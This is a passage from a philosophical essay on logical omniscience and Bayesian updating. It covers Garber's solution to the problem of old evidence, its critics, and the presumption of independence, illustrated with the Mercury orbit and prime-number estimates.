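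The table still assumes too much. It treats the buyer as finding out whether the conditional is true, when they might instead have found that the number is a multiple of six with the wrong digit sum. A buyer who did not know any better could in principle learn that by opening the crate, but not by doing arithmetic, which can only show whether A entails B.

Suppose the buyer's worlds also differ over whether the entailment holds. The buyer could plan to lower A to 0.3 if it does and raise A to 0.9 if it doesn't, leaving B at 0.3 either way. If the buyer considers the two findings equally likely, the planned credences in A average 0.6, which is the buyer's current credence. The rule requires only this, so the buyer may keep B fixed, as someone with good independent grounds for B would want to. It is reasonable for A to become more probable if the entailment fails, because a claim with fewer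 consequences has fewer ways to be false.

Because the buyer has no credence in the entailment, the weights can make it arbitrarily improbable. If it is improbable enough, any new credences that make B at least as probable as A can form part of an acceptable plan. The rule then adds nothing to the requirement of coherence, and gives the buyer no basis for choosing between lowering A and raising B.

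Another difficulty is that a person surprised by a logical connection had no plan for learning of it. Pettigrew also allows the rule to apply to dispositions, meaning what the person would have done on learning each thing. A buyer who has just noticed the connection could try to imagine what they would have said beforehand, but they would then be guessing the joint credence that was left undefined.

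### When it is irrational not to reason

If people may believe almost anything until they rule something out, it might seem that they never have to think. Pettigrew answers, as Hacking had, with a theorem that Good published in 1967. It shows that people who will use new information properly should never expect free information to make their decisions worse, and should expect it to make their decisions better if it might change what they do.

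Reasoning takes effort, but one can weigh that effort against the expected benefit. For example, an exam question worth ten points might ask whether Peirce's law is a tautology. A student with a credence of 0.7 that it is can answer "yes" at once and expect seven points, or draw up the truth table and expect ten. If the three extra points are worth more to the student than the effort of working through four rows, it is irrational to skip the table.

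The standard varies from person to person, which seems right. Pettigrew has taught logic for years, so he could confirm one of De Morgan's laws with almost no effort and would be irrational to doubt it. A beginner might reasonably remain unsure. The standard also doesn't require a line between obvious and unobvious entailments, which was the source of the difficulty about long proofs. Each step of a proof may take little effort even though a thousand steps take a lot. If a being could reason without effort, rationality would require it to be logically omniscient, though it might still need effort to gather evidence about the world.

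Good's theorem relies on expected values, so it needs credences in worlds. Where a person lacks them, Pettigrew considers every way of filling them in, and holds that the person must do the reasoning only if it is worth doing on all of them. This standard is lenient about unnoticed logical relations. The egg buyer has no credence in whether A entails B, and some ways of filling one in make the entailment so improbable that checking for it would waste time. So by this standard the buyer cannot be at fault for failing to check, however easy the check.

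### Whether anything would count as a mistake

A critic may suspect that nobody ever violates norms of this kind. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, raises this objection to a view close to Pettigrew's. On that view, proposed by the philosopher Robbie Williams, a person's credences should obey the laws of probability relative to the worlds that, for that person, *might* be actual. Suppose a logic class has just proved a theorem, and a student who understood every step still doubts it. She can say that for her the theorem might be false, so the relevant worlds include one in which it is false, and the norm permits her doubt.

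The same defence works for probabilities that don't add up. Suppose someone gives rain a 50% chance, snow a 50% chance, and "rain or snow" a 75% chance. If rain and snow exclude each other, the last figure should be 100%, but we can suppose that the person thinks it might both rain and snow. Dogramaci holds that it is never correct to call people irrational when we could make sense of them just by supposing that they allow for one more possibility, and that if there are no limits on what might be true for someone, we could always do this.

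Pettigrew replies that, on his own version, a particular person may still have to be certain of some claims even if there is no claim that everybody must be certain of. For example, he has proved many times that "if p, then q" implies "if not q, then not p", so he has ruled out every world in which it fails and must be certain of it. He could still violate this requirement if some malfunction left his credence at 0.5 after the proof.

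This reply succeeds only if there is a fact about which worlds he has ruled out, apart from the credences he ends up with. Pettigrew thinks there is, because he regards ruling out worlds and setting credences as separate processes. But he says little about what it takes to rule out a world, and Dogramaci's charge is strongest here. To an observer, a credence of 0.5 after a proof could reflect either a malfunction or a world that the proof failed to rule out. Williams suggested that accepting classical logic might limit people's possibilities whatever they say about them. He recognised that anyone who accepted classical logic and the axioms of arithmetic would then have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem.

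Dogramaci does not extend the charge to Hacking, who tied the requirements to what a person knows. He adopts Hacking's idea with two changes. In his version, the requirements depend on what people are in a position to know, since people could otherwise escape them by refusing to believe things. They also apply only to claims that people are considering or ought to consider, because, as the philosopher Gilbert Harman observed, drawing every available conclusion would clutter the mind. A hiker who knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, and that she is near one, has to conclude that she is in danger, but she has no duty to work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

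Once the egg buyer is considering both claims and can know that A is never true without B, Dogramaci requires them to raise their credence in B or lower their credence in A until their credence in B is at least as high. He does not say which to change or by how much. Someone who gives both California claims 98% already complies, so they need not change anything when they notice the implication, but on the commenter's method both credences have to change.

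### Counting the steps a person can take

Skipper and Bjerring also find Hacking's theory too permissive. It does not require people to respect any entailments, even trivial ones, and they agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that it counts people as rational as long as they are unaware of their own incoherence. But they do not think banning worlds that violate trivial entailments is the remedy, because that would remove every impossible world. A long proof is a series of trivial steps, so a world that respects each step respects the whole proof.

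The model puts no restrictions on impossible worlds and instead describes what a person can work out. Each person can take up to n inference steps, and A *n-entails* B if someone can get from A to B in n steps or fewer. A person who can take five steps may be able to get from A to B, and from B to C, but not from A to C. People in the model therefore have some competence without being omniscient.

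An impossible world in this model is a list of sentences, which may include A but neither B nor "not B". Such gaps are closer to nostalgebraist's empty rows than anything in Pettigrew's framework, where each world settles every claim in which the person has a credence. A world may even contain A and B separately without containing "A and B", so Skipper and Bjerring can't use the credence in the conjunction to calculate a conditional credence. Instead, they calculate the credence in B given A by taking the worlds that contain A and finding the share of their probability that belongs to worlds that also contain B.

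Reasoning adds sentences to worlds, and each world keeps its probability. Suppose the egg buyer gives 0.6 to a world that contains only A, 0.3 to one that contains only B, and 0.1 to one that contains neither. When the buyer works out that A implies B, the first world gains B. Credence in A stays at 0.6, and credence in B rises from 0.3 to 0.9. If half of the 0.6 had been on a world that already contained both claims, and no world had contained only B, credence in B would still have started at 0.3 but risen only to 0.6. The general theorem is that if A n-entails B, a person with credence x in A can reach a credence of at least x in B within n steps.

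The credence in A never falls, because reasoning cannot remove a sentence from a world or reduce the world's probability. This makes the model a poor guide to revising beliefs. People who are confident that B is false should often give up A when they learn that A implies B. In the model, they can infer "not A" from "not B", but a world that already contained A will then contain both A and "not A". That world keeps its probability, whereas conditioning would have eliminated it.

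Pettigrew regards the two projects as complementary because Skipper and Bjerring explain how someone comes to learn a logical fact, while his own rule governs how that person's credences change afterwards. This avoids the problem with A, but the choice of new credences again depends on his rule, which barely constrains it.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the model describes what people can infer, not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring doubt that a formal theory should prescribe which inferences to make. Someone who drew every conclusion within reach would accumulate many trivial beliefs, and nobody expects a theory of evidence to specify which facts are worth collecting.

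### Separate credences for separate questions

All these models give a person one set of credences at a time. In Elga and Rayo's *fragmented* decision theory, a person has several sets, each coherent, and acts on whichever one goes with the present situation. Someone thinking about state politics might give 98% to California still being a US state in 2100, and at least as much to the US existing then. The same person, thinking about how long countries last, might give the US only 95%. Each set respects the fact that the California claim implies the US claim, but the 98% from the first set conflicts with the 95% from the second.

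Leaving the joint probabilities undefined suits the California example better than impossible worlds do, since the person knew all along that there can't be a US state without a US. It also explains how their numbers can conflict even if they never took the impossible row seriously. When both questions come up together, the person needs credences for that situation too. Elga and Rayo require obvious logical information to become available as attention shifts, so the new credences should respect the implication, but either 95% for both claims or 98% for both would do that.

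Schwarz (2026) finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds but still too crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, yet fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that explains this. He thinks the real difficulty is retrieving information in the form a task requires from a memory that stores it in many forms. Retrieval can fail because the information is too hard to convert or because the memory is badly indexed. He is not sure that any simple, systematic model could cover all these failures without describing in detail how a particular mind works.

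## Writing a rule of inference into the prior

Under the independence prior, noticing that A entails B can never make A more probable. Yet scientists often seem to gain confidence in a theory by noticing what it implies. In 1915 Albert Einstein found that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, gives the right orbit for Mercury. Astronomers had known for more than fifty years that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts a little further each century than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein had not used this anomaly to build his theory, and he wrote that he had heart palpitations when he discovered that the theory implied it.

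Suppose a physicist gives general relativity a credence of 0.4 and the anomaly 0.99, treats them as independent, and then learns that the theory implies the anomaly. Deleting the row where the theory is true and the anomaly is false lowers the credence in the theory from 0.4 to 0.398. A physicist who was certain of the anomaly would have given that row zero probability, so the credence in the theory would stay at 0.4.

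In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised a more general difficulty, now called the *problem of old evidence*. Bayesians usually say that evidence supports a theory if conditioning on it raises the credence in the theory. But conditioning on a fact that is already certain rules out no possibilities, so it leaves every credence unchanged. Mercury's orbit therefore could not support general relativity for anyone who already knew about the orbit. This looks absurd, because physicists have long regarded the orbit as some of the best evidence for the theory.

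In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber answered that Einstein became more confident in his theory because he learned that it implies Mercury's orbit, which was already known. If Einstein had designed the theory to fit the orbit, he would have known about the fit from the start, and it would have influenced his first credence in the theory. A logically omniscient scientist is always in that position, so Bayesians need an account of learning logical facts to explain what happened to Einstein.

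Garber's answer concerns how Einstein's confidence actually rose in 1915. A different question is why we still call the orbit good evidence, even though thinking about it no longer makes us more confident. To answer that, Garber was content to ask what people would have thought if they had not known about the orbit.

### Evolving probability and conditioning

Garber compares two models of what happens when someone learns that A entails B. On the *evolving probability* model, which he finds in I. J. Good's work, the person raises their credence in B given A to 1, then adjusts their other credences until they are as coherent as possible. On the conditioning model, the person already had a credence in the sentence "A entails B", and each new credence equals their old credence conditional on that sentence.

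Garber has three reasons for preferring conditioning. One is that the evolving probability model does not determine the new credences, so the egg buyer would still not know whether to lower A or raise B. Garber suspects that in real cases the outcome depends on how strongly the person already suspected the entailment, which the model leaves out.

Another reason is that, under evolving probability, people would condition when they learned about the world but use a looser procedure when they learned a theorem. Garber sees no basis for the difference. He thinks not knowing the first prime number after a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. Using the looser procedure for both would remove the difference, but then ordinary evidence would not determine new credences either.

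The reason he considers most serious is that evolving probability cannot explain the Mercury case. Einstein was already certain of the orbit, so his credence in the orbit given his theory was already 1. The model requires only that this credence be 1, so Einstein would not need to change any of his credences.

### An entailment as an unanalysed sentence

Conditioning on "A entails B" is pointless if coherence already requires certainty about it. Garber's solution depends on what a Bayesian model is meant to do. One aim is to build a scientific robot whose language can express every possible hypothesis and piece of evidence. The robot's possibilities would be the logically possible ones, so it would have to be certain of every logical truth. Garber doubts that anyone could construct such a language and points out that working statisticians do not try. They use Bayesian methods more like a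 hand-held calculator, entering only the sentences that matter to the problem.

On the calculator, "h entails e" can be a single unit with no internal structure, just like the hypothesis h and the evidence e. The user still knows what the sentence means, and uses that knowledge to choose a prior and to judge whether someone has proved the entailment. But the calculator contains only three basic sentences and their eight combinations of truth values. A person who gives "h entails e" a credence of 0.4 is not guaranteed to lose money betting on it, because the sentence is true in four of the eight combinations and false in the other four. The person must still be certain of sentences that are true in all eight, such as "h or not h".

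So far the calculator would accept almost anything. Someone could be certain of h and certain that h entails e, and yet doubt e. Garber therefore adds a condition, which he calls K*:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B")

The prior gives zero credence to one of the eight possible combinations of truth values, the one in which A is true, A entails B, and B is false. The person has to know how to draw a conclusion from an entailment, but can be unsure which entailments hold.

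### What K* secures and what it leaves open

K* builds *modus ponens* into the prior. This is the rule for inferring B from A and "A entails B". Someone who becomes certain that A entails B also becomes certain of the material conditional "if A, then B", and of B given A. *Modus tollens*, the rule for inferring "not A" from "not B" and "A entails B", also follows. Someone who learns that A entails B and that B is false must therefore give A probability zero. They must do the same if they learn that A entails two contradictory claims.

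Other familiar facts about entailment do not follow from K*. A person who satisfies K* may be sure that A entails B and that B entails C, but doubt that A entails C. They may also be sure that A entails B and that A entails C, but doubt that A entails "B and C". Garber could have added a condition for each of these, but each would have brought the person closer to omniscience.

K* also doesn't determine how much the credences in A and B change when someone learns the entailment. Suppose the egg buyer starts from the independence prior but now also has a credence in "A entails B". Under K*, none of that credence can go to the row "A and not B", but the buyer can divide it among the other three rows in any way. Each line below divides it differently, and all of them keep the original credences in the four combinations.

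| Entailment, with A and B | Entailment, with B and not A | Entailment, with neither | A after learning it | B after learning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

In the top line, the entailment has probability one half within each row that allows it, so conditioning on it gives the same result as conditioning on the material conditional. The commenter's method is therefore the special case of Garber's in which the entailment is equally likely in every row that allows it. In the middle line the probability of B stays the same, and in the bottom line the probability of A rises.

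However, the buyer cannot treat A, B and the entailment as three independent claims. Multiplying their credences would give some credence to the row that K* rules out, unless the entailment's credence were zero.

Garber proved that K* does not reintroduce logical omniscience. In a language with infinitely many basic sentences, and an entailment sentence for every pair of claims built from them, there is a prior that satisfies K* and is uncertain about every entailment except those from a tautology to a contradiction, which get zero. In his proof, "A entails B" behaves like some sentence that is incompatible with A, such as "not A". Nobody should want the resulting credences, because a person who had them would drop their credence in A to zero on learning that A entailed anything at all, unless A was a tautology.

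### From 0.4 to 0.75

Another of Garber's theorems covers old evidence, where the person is already certain of e. For any credences between 0 and 1 in h and in "h entails e", there are infinitely many priors with those credences that satisfy K* and on which learning the entailment raises the person's credence in h. The theorem excludes some special cases, such as when h contradicts e.

In his example, h and "h entails e" each have a credence of 0.4. Since e is certain, only the four combinations of their truth values matter. The table compares his prior with two others that also give each statement a credence of 0.4.

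| Combination | Garber's prior | Independent | Negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true and entails e | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0 |
| h is true and does not entail e | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| h is false and entails e | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| h is false and does not entail e | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| *Credence in h after learning the entailment* | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 |

Learning the entailment eliminates the two rows without it, leaving a total probability of 0.4. In Garber's prior, 0.3 of that belongs to h, so the probability of h rises to 0.75. Under independence, h has 0.16 of the 0.4, so its probability stays at 0.4.

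All three priors satisfy K*, because the row it forbids is one in which e is false, and certainty about e already gives that row probability zero. The rise to 0.75 therefore comes entirely from the correlation that Garber put into the prior. He notes that the probability of h rises exactly when the person thinks the entailment more likely if h is true than if h is false. In his example these credences are 0.75 and about 0.17.

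It is not obvious why anyone should think this, since whether a theory entails something is a matter of logic and does not depend on whether the theory is true. Garber says he could not find an illuminating description of the cases in which the correlation is reasonable. He would not expect it between a hypothesis in biology and Kepler's laws, for example. He left it to historians to check whether Einstein's prior had the required form.

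### Whether the symbol means "entails"

Bas van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, doubted that Garber had identified what Einstein learned. K* would also hold if "A entails B" were just an odd way of writing "A and B", because "A and B" together with A guarantees B. A stubborn Bayesian could have insisted that Einstein must have conditioned on something, named it without knowing what it was, and proved the same theorems. For van Fraassen, Garber's proposal improves on this only if the sentence Einstein is supposed to have learned really means that the theory implies the orbit.

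Van Fraassen therefore adds a counterpart of *conditional proof*, the rule by which one shows that A entails B by assuming A and deriving B. His version requires people to be certain that A entails B if no state of opinion they could reach by conditioning would give any credence to "A and not B". But conditioning never raises a credence of zero, so someone who is certain of Mercury's orbit would have to be certain that every theory entails it, and the problem of old evidence would return. He proves that under this rule the entailment always has the same credence as the material conditional.

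Garber had already refused to let certainty about the material conditional bring certainty about the entailment, since a person might be certain of the conditional only because they are certain that A is false. Someone who derives Mercury's orbit from general relativity by using the observed orbit as an extra premise has not shown that the theory entails it, so a sensible version of conditional proof would exclude such premises. Van Fraassen foresaw a repair like this and objected that it would depend on the opinions people might have had without the old evidence, which nobody can determine. But we can check whether a derivation uses the observed orbit without knowing anyone's opinions. Van Fraassen is right that K* does not give the symbol its meaning. The person using the calculator supplies the meaning and has to choose credences that suit it.

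Ellery Eells noticed another oddity, which Colin Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017) calls selective blindness. On Garber's account, a person must be certain of "if U, then V" when it is a tautology, but may doubt "h entails e" even when h and e have exactly the same logical form as U and V. Garber considered a similar worry and replied that one can be certain that a conditional is true without being certain that it is true by logic alone. He was also willing to require certainty about entailments that depend only on words like "and" and "or", since the implications of scientific theories usually depend on much more.

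### Where the correlation could come from

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), Richard Jeffrey tried to explain why learning an entailment should favour a theory. His example was Isaac Newton's explanation of the tides. Jeffrey conjectured that Newton, before he knew the detailed facts about the tides, expected his theory of gravity to imply the truth about them. If the theory was true, it could not imply anything false about them.

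David Lewis helped to turn this into an argument. Suppose a physicist is certain of e, and sure that h entails either e or "not e", but has not worked out which. If h is true, it must entail e, because K* gives no credence to h being true while entailing something false. If h is false, it might entail either, and we can suppose the physicist thinks them equally likely. If the physicist's credence in h is 0.4, the credence in "h entails e" is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and learning that h entails e raises the credence in h to 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. It rises because the physicist has ruled out the cases in which h entails "not e", and h is false in all of those.

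Physicists are not always sure that a new theory has any bearing on a given fact. John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore helped Jeffrey to weaken this assumption. Their version requires that learning that h entails either e or "not e" does not lower a person's credence in h. If this condition holds, and the person thinks h might imply something false about the matter, then learning that h entails e must raise their credence in h.

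The requirement excludes cases where an entailment ought to count against a theory. Jeffrey imagines a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light. This would count against the theory, because it probably implies that value only because it is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory implies everything.

John Earman found that Jeffrey's requirement has a strange consequence, and Jan Sprenger (2015) repeats the finding in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*. Suppose the person thinks h is equally likely to entail e and to entail "not e". Learning which one h entails then removes half of the remaining credence but none of h's share, so h must end up at least twice as probable as it began. A theory that starts above 0.5 cannot double in probability, and Earman objects that old evidence should be able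 to support probable theories too.

But equal credences do not suit someone who already trusts the theory. A physicist who gives h a credence of 0.8, and is sure that it entails either e or "not e", must give "h entails e" at least 0.8, because h can entail "not e" only if h is false. Learning that h entails e can still raise this physicist's credence in h, but cannot double it.

Sprenger's more troubling objection is that making precise predictions about Mercury makes a theory worth pursuing, but not more likely to be true. Karl Popper argued that a theory with more content is less probable, because it could be wrong in more ways. Jeffrey needs only that the person's credence in h not fall when they learn that h implies something about Mercury, but on Popper's view it should fall.

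Earman suggested two replacements for Jeffrey's requirement. One was that h be more probable if it entails e than if it entails neither e nor "not e", which Sprenger thinks comes close to assuming the conclusion. The other was that the person be certain from the outset that h entails either e or "not e". Earman thought this was too strong an assumption to make about Einstein, who admitted in his paper on Mercury that he could not prove his solution was the only one.

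### Independence before the evidence

Sprenger's own solution gets the correlation from the evidence. He starts from the credences of an imagined scientist who understands the theories but does not know the full observational record, so that e is not yet certain. He then assumes that if h is false, whether h entails e has no bearing on e. Suppose we know that Steven has had to cancel a ski trip, and he tells us that he would buy a new jacket if he were going. This gives us no reason to think that he will buy one.

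The scientist must also be certain of e if h is true and entails it, and less than certain of e if h is true but does not entail it. (The exact limit on the second credence depends on how h and the entailment are related, and is 1 if they are independent.) In the following example, h and "h entails e" are independent and each has a credence of 0.4. The credence in e is 1 if h is true and entails it, and 0.2 in every other row.

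| Combination | Before learning e | After learning e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true and entails e | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| h is true and does not entail e | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| h is false and entails e | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| h is false and does not entail e | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| *Total credence in h* | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Learning e raises the probability of the top row, the only one in which e had to be true. Afterwards h and the entailment are correlated, and learning the entailment raises the probability of h from 0.63 to 0.77. So a person can start by treating a theory's truth and its implications as unrelated, and learning the evidence will produce the correlation that Garber had to stipulate.

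The disadvantage is that Einstein never had these credences. Van Fraassen had already asked how the physicists of 1915 could have been ignorant of Mercury's orbit. Science in the preceding century would have had to go very differently, and we can hardly say what people would then have thought of Einstein. Sprenger replies that he needs no alternative history, because scientists routinely judge how probable data would be if a hypothesis were true, even when they already have the data. A statistical hypothesis often determines that probability. The reply is convincing for the probability of e given a theory, but less so for the credence in "h entails e", since no statistical model specifies how likely a theory is to have a consequence that nobody has yet derived.

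### Whether the orbit or the derivation supports the theory

Howson rejects the whole approach. A code that turns sentences into numbers can translate "h entails e" into a statement of arithmetic, and he finds it bizarre that a fact about numbers should support a theory of gravity. On Garber's account, the support for general relativity came from the derivation of Mercury's orbit, so physicists, including Einstein, were mistaken to say that the orbit itself supports the theory.

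Howson thinks an older form of Bayesianism can explain why they were right. Its probabilities measure how plausible one claim makes another, regardless of what anyone knows. Astronomers had measured the unexplained part of Mercury's motion at about 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5, and Einstein calculated 43. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) General relativity therefore makes the observation practically certain, while the older theory makes it extremely improbable. If the observation is 10,000 times as probable on Einstein's theory, a starting probability of 0.01 for that theory rises to 0.99. Howson thinks the exact starting probability is unimportant as long as it is not negligible.

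This explains well why the orbit still counts as evidence today, but it is an incomplete account of 1915, because anyone who makes the calculation must already know what the theory implies about Mercury. Howson accepts that discovering the entailment was almost certainly the immediate cause of the increase in confidence, but says that a drug could also have caused one. But unlike a drug, a derivation gives people a reason, and Garber's model is about how they should respond to it.

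Howson also defends omniscience as an ideal. No machine can recognise every logical truth, yet nobody proposes to weaken deductive logic for that reason, and he sees no more need to weaken probability. But we can use logic to check a finished proof without first assigning any credences. Einstein needed some credence in his theory before he finished the calculation, and an ideal that assumes he had already finished it gives him no guidance.

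### Explanations that are not entailments

Many theories make the evidence likely without entailing it. In *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015), Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson wanted to cover these theories too. In their version, the person learns that h adequately explains e, and also has a credence in whether h's nearest rival does. The person need not be certain of e.

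They assume that h is more probable if only h explains e than if only the rival does or neither does. They also assume that if both explain e, h is more probable than if only the rival does, and at least as probable as if neither does. The credence in h given that h explains e is an average over the cases where the rival explains e and where it doesn't, and so is the credence in h given that h does not explain e. Every value in the first average is at least as high as every value in the second, so learning that h explains e raises the credence in h, barring extreme cases.

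Howson objects that ordinary standards of explanation settle whether h explains e, so someone who knows those standards and is still unsure is incoherent. The objection works only if we require logical omniscience, which Garber had given up.

David Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts Garber's solution for entailments, for the sake of argument, but doubts that it extends to inductive explanations. Suppose doctors know that a patient has lung cancer, and then learn that smoking explains lung cancer. If they worked this out from statistics they already had, those statistics already determined how likely the patient was to be a smoker, and the explanation adds nothing. If they have just obtained the statistics, they have new evidence, so the problem of old evidence doesn't arise.

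Kinney also considers a case without statistics. Two materials are stored together in a warehouse for the only time ever, and the warehouse burns down. A later theory gives such a fire some probability less than 1. Kinney sees no justification, when there have been no similar events, for assuming that the theory is more likely to explain the fire if the theory is true, though this might seem plausible.

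Fitelson suggested to Kinney a different reading, on which the person learns that a theory fits the data rather than explains them. For instance, a theory might imply that one quantity is always a fixed multiple of another, and someone might then find that the corresponding line best fits some old data. Kinney replies that the theory entails the line, so Garber's approach still applies. His reply also extends Garber's approach to theories that only make an event probable, since these still entail statements about probabilities.

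Kinney raises a similar objection to extending Sprenger's solution to explanations. A false theory can explain a great deal. For example, a well-known model in economics makes it less surprising that electronics shops cluster together, even though it assumes that people move along a line. If true theories are no more likely than false ones to explain a fact, Sprenger needs the explanation itself to make the fact more probable, and Kinney thinks the statistics already do that.

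In *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (2019), Benjamin Eva and Stephan Hartmann regard no existing solution to the problem of old evidence as definitive. They propose that a hypothesis gains support when people become more confident that it is the only way to account for the known evidence. On this view, learning that a rival theory can't account for that evidence could support general relativity, even if nobody learned anything new about what general relativity implies.

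Stephen Yablo (2026) uses a coin example in *Fine-Grained Evidence* to question conditioning itself. Suppose two people have each tossed a fair coin, and someone tells us only that the coins did not both land tails. The chance that both landed heads is 1/3. But if we see one coin land heads, without being able to tell whose it is, the chance is 1/2. In both cases we learn that at least one coin landed heads, so Yablo argues that the right update can depend on what appears to have made a claim true.

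The acupuncture theory raises the same difficulty for entailments. One person might derive the red shift from a plausible assumption of the theory, while another derives it from a contradiction in the theory. Both have learned that the theory entails the red shift, but only the second should abandon the theory. The usual Bayesian response is to condition on everything one has learned. Yablo doubts that people can do this when the full circumstances are too complicated for them to have had a prior credence in. But the missing fact here is short, so the second person can add "the theory is inconsistent" to Garber's calculator and condition on that too.

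## Independence as an estimate that later arguments revise

nostalgebraist objected that nobody really holds the independence prior. But people often multiply probabilities without firmly believing the product. They need a number to work with, and they expect to change it if someone points out a connection they missed. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, defend independence in this role, as a default for making estimates. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to make advanced AI systems safe, though most of their examples come from mathematics.

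The *expected value* of a quantity X, written E[X], is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The *presumption of independence* is the rule of estimating E[XY] as E[X] × E[Y] until someone finds a reason to think that X and Y are related. To apply it to two claims, A and B, let X be 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false, and define Y likewise for B. Then XY is 1 if both claims are true and 0 otherwise, so the rule gives "A and B" the same probability as the independence prior does.

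The mathematician Terence Tao had already described the rule in a 2012 blog post. He also described a companion rule for events with an obvious connection, which is to treat them as independent apart from whatever causes that connection.

Revising such an estimate can give very different numbers from conditioning. Suppose someone draws a whole number at random from 1 to 600. They know from a count that 100 of these numbers are multiples of six and that 200 have digits adding up to a multiple of three, but they have not noticed that every number in the first group is also in the second. They estimate the probability that the number has both properties as 1/6 × 1/3, or 1/18. When they notice the connection, they raise this estimate to 1/6 and leave the two separate probabilities alone. If they had conditioned on the material conditional instead, they would have got probabilities of 1/16 for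 a multiple of six and 3/8 for the digit property. Both are wrong, because the original counts were correct.

The egg buyer cannot revise in this way, because the entailment rules out the buyer's separate credences. The presumption of independence is most useful when the separate figures are well founded and only how to combine them is in doubt, as is common in the study of prime numbers.

### Pairs of primes

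A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. According to the prime number theorem, about 1 in ln n of the numbers near n are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about 1 in 14. Any particular number either is prime or isn't, but someone who hasn't checked can treat "n is prime" as a chance event with probability 1/ln n.

Suppose someone wants to know how often two consecutive numbers, n and n + 1, are both prime. If they presume independence, the probability for each n is 1/(ln n)². Adding these probabilities up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs. The total grows without limit as n increases, so the same reasoning implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs. In fact, the only pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

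Christiano and colleagues use this mistake to distinguish two sources of uncertainty. One is chance. The same method predicts about one pair of primes n and n + 2 between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several would not be very surprising (there are four). The other is the possibility that someone will find a connection that overturns the calculation. The probability of 1 allowed only for chance, so no one should have bet their savings on it. To bet sensibly, they would also need a probability that they had missed a connection, which the presumption of independence does not provide.

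Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The first estimate for them is the same, because the calculation ignores the distance between the numbers. But here, accounting for the connections changes the estimate without reducing it to almost nothing.

The numbers n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, so both are odd half the time. Independence would make both odd only a quarter of the time, so the estimate should double. Of any three consecutive values of n, one is a multiple of three and another makes n + 2 a multiple of three, leaving one for which neither is. Independence would give a chance of (2/3)², or 4/9, instead of 1/3, so the estimate should also be multiplied by 1/3 ÷ 4/9, or 3/4. For any larger prime p, the same argument gives a factor of (1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)².

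| Connection added | Factor | Estimated twin prime pairs below a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,247 |
| Both numbers are odd or both are even | 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.97 | 8,248 |

A direct count gives 8,169 pairs. The first estimate is about 24% too low and the last is about 1% too high. If the pairs were scattered at random with an average of 8,248, the count would typically differ from that average by about 90, and the actual difference is 79.

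Christiano and colleagues use a simpler formula, N/(ln N)², which gives only 5,239 pairs below a million. The estimate is lower because the formula gives every number up to N the same chance of being prime as a number near N. They make the same correction for divisibility, which raises the estimate by about 30%. A conjecture by G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood implies that no further correction matters in the long run, but it is unproven, so someone could still find another connection that matters.

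Even the figure of 1/ln n can be derived by presuming independence. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a prime p divides 1 in p numbers. Christiano and colleagues treat divisibility by different primes as independent and multiply 1 − 1/p over all the smaller primes. If the smaller primes are as common as this rule implies, the product is close to 1/ln n.

The independence assumption is not exact. For numbers near a million, the product over all smaller primes is about 4%, while the true proportion of primes is about 7%. If we use only the primes below 1,000, which are enough because every composite number up to a million has a prime factor in that range, the product is about 8%. As in the California example, the answer depends on which events we treat as independent.

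### The record on equations

Fermat's last theorem states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. It took centuries to prove, but a rough estimate takes only a few lines.

Let b be no larger than a. Then a^n + b^n is between a^n and 2a^n, a range that contains a^n whole numbers. Exactly a of these have the form a^n + b^n, one for each b, and about (2^(1/n) − 1) × a are perfect nth powers. If the two groups are unrelated, the expected number of overlaps is the product of their sizes divided by a^n, which is (2^(1/n) − 1) / a^(n−2). Summing this over every a gives the expected number of solutions to a^n + b^n = c^n. The sum diverges if n is 2 or 3, though very slowly if n is 3. For larger n it is small.

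| Exponent n | Estimated probability of a solution | Actual solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Infinitely many |
| 3 | 100% | None |
| 4 | 2.8% | None |
| 5 | 0.14% | None |
| 6 and above | 0.005% in total | None |

Christiano and colleagues then revise the estimate for fourth powers as they notice more facts. Checking a small case lowers it from 2.8% to 2.3%. Multiplying a, b and c by the same number turns one solution into another, so the possible solutions are not independent, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%. Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%. The last two of these four observations are true but move the estimate away from the correct answer. Checking more small cases has a much larger effect, and soon gives a probability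 of 99.99% that there is no solution for any n above 3.

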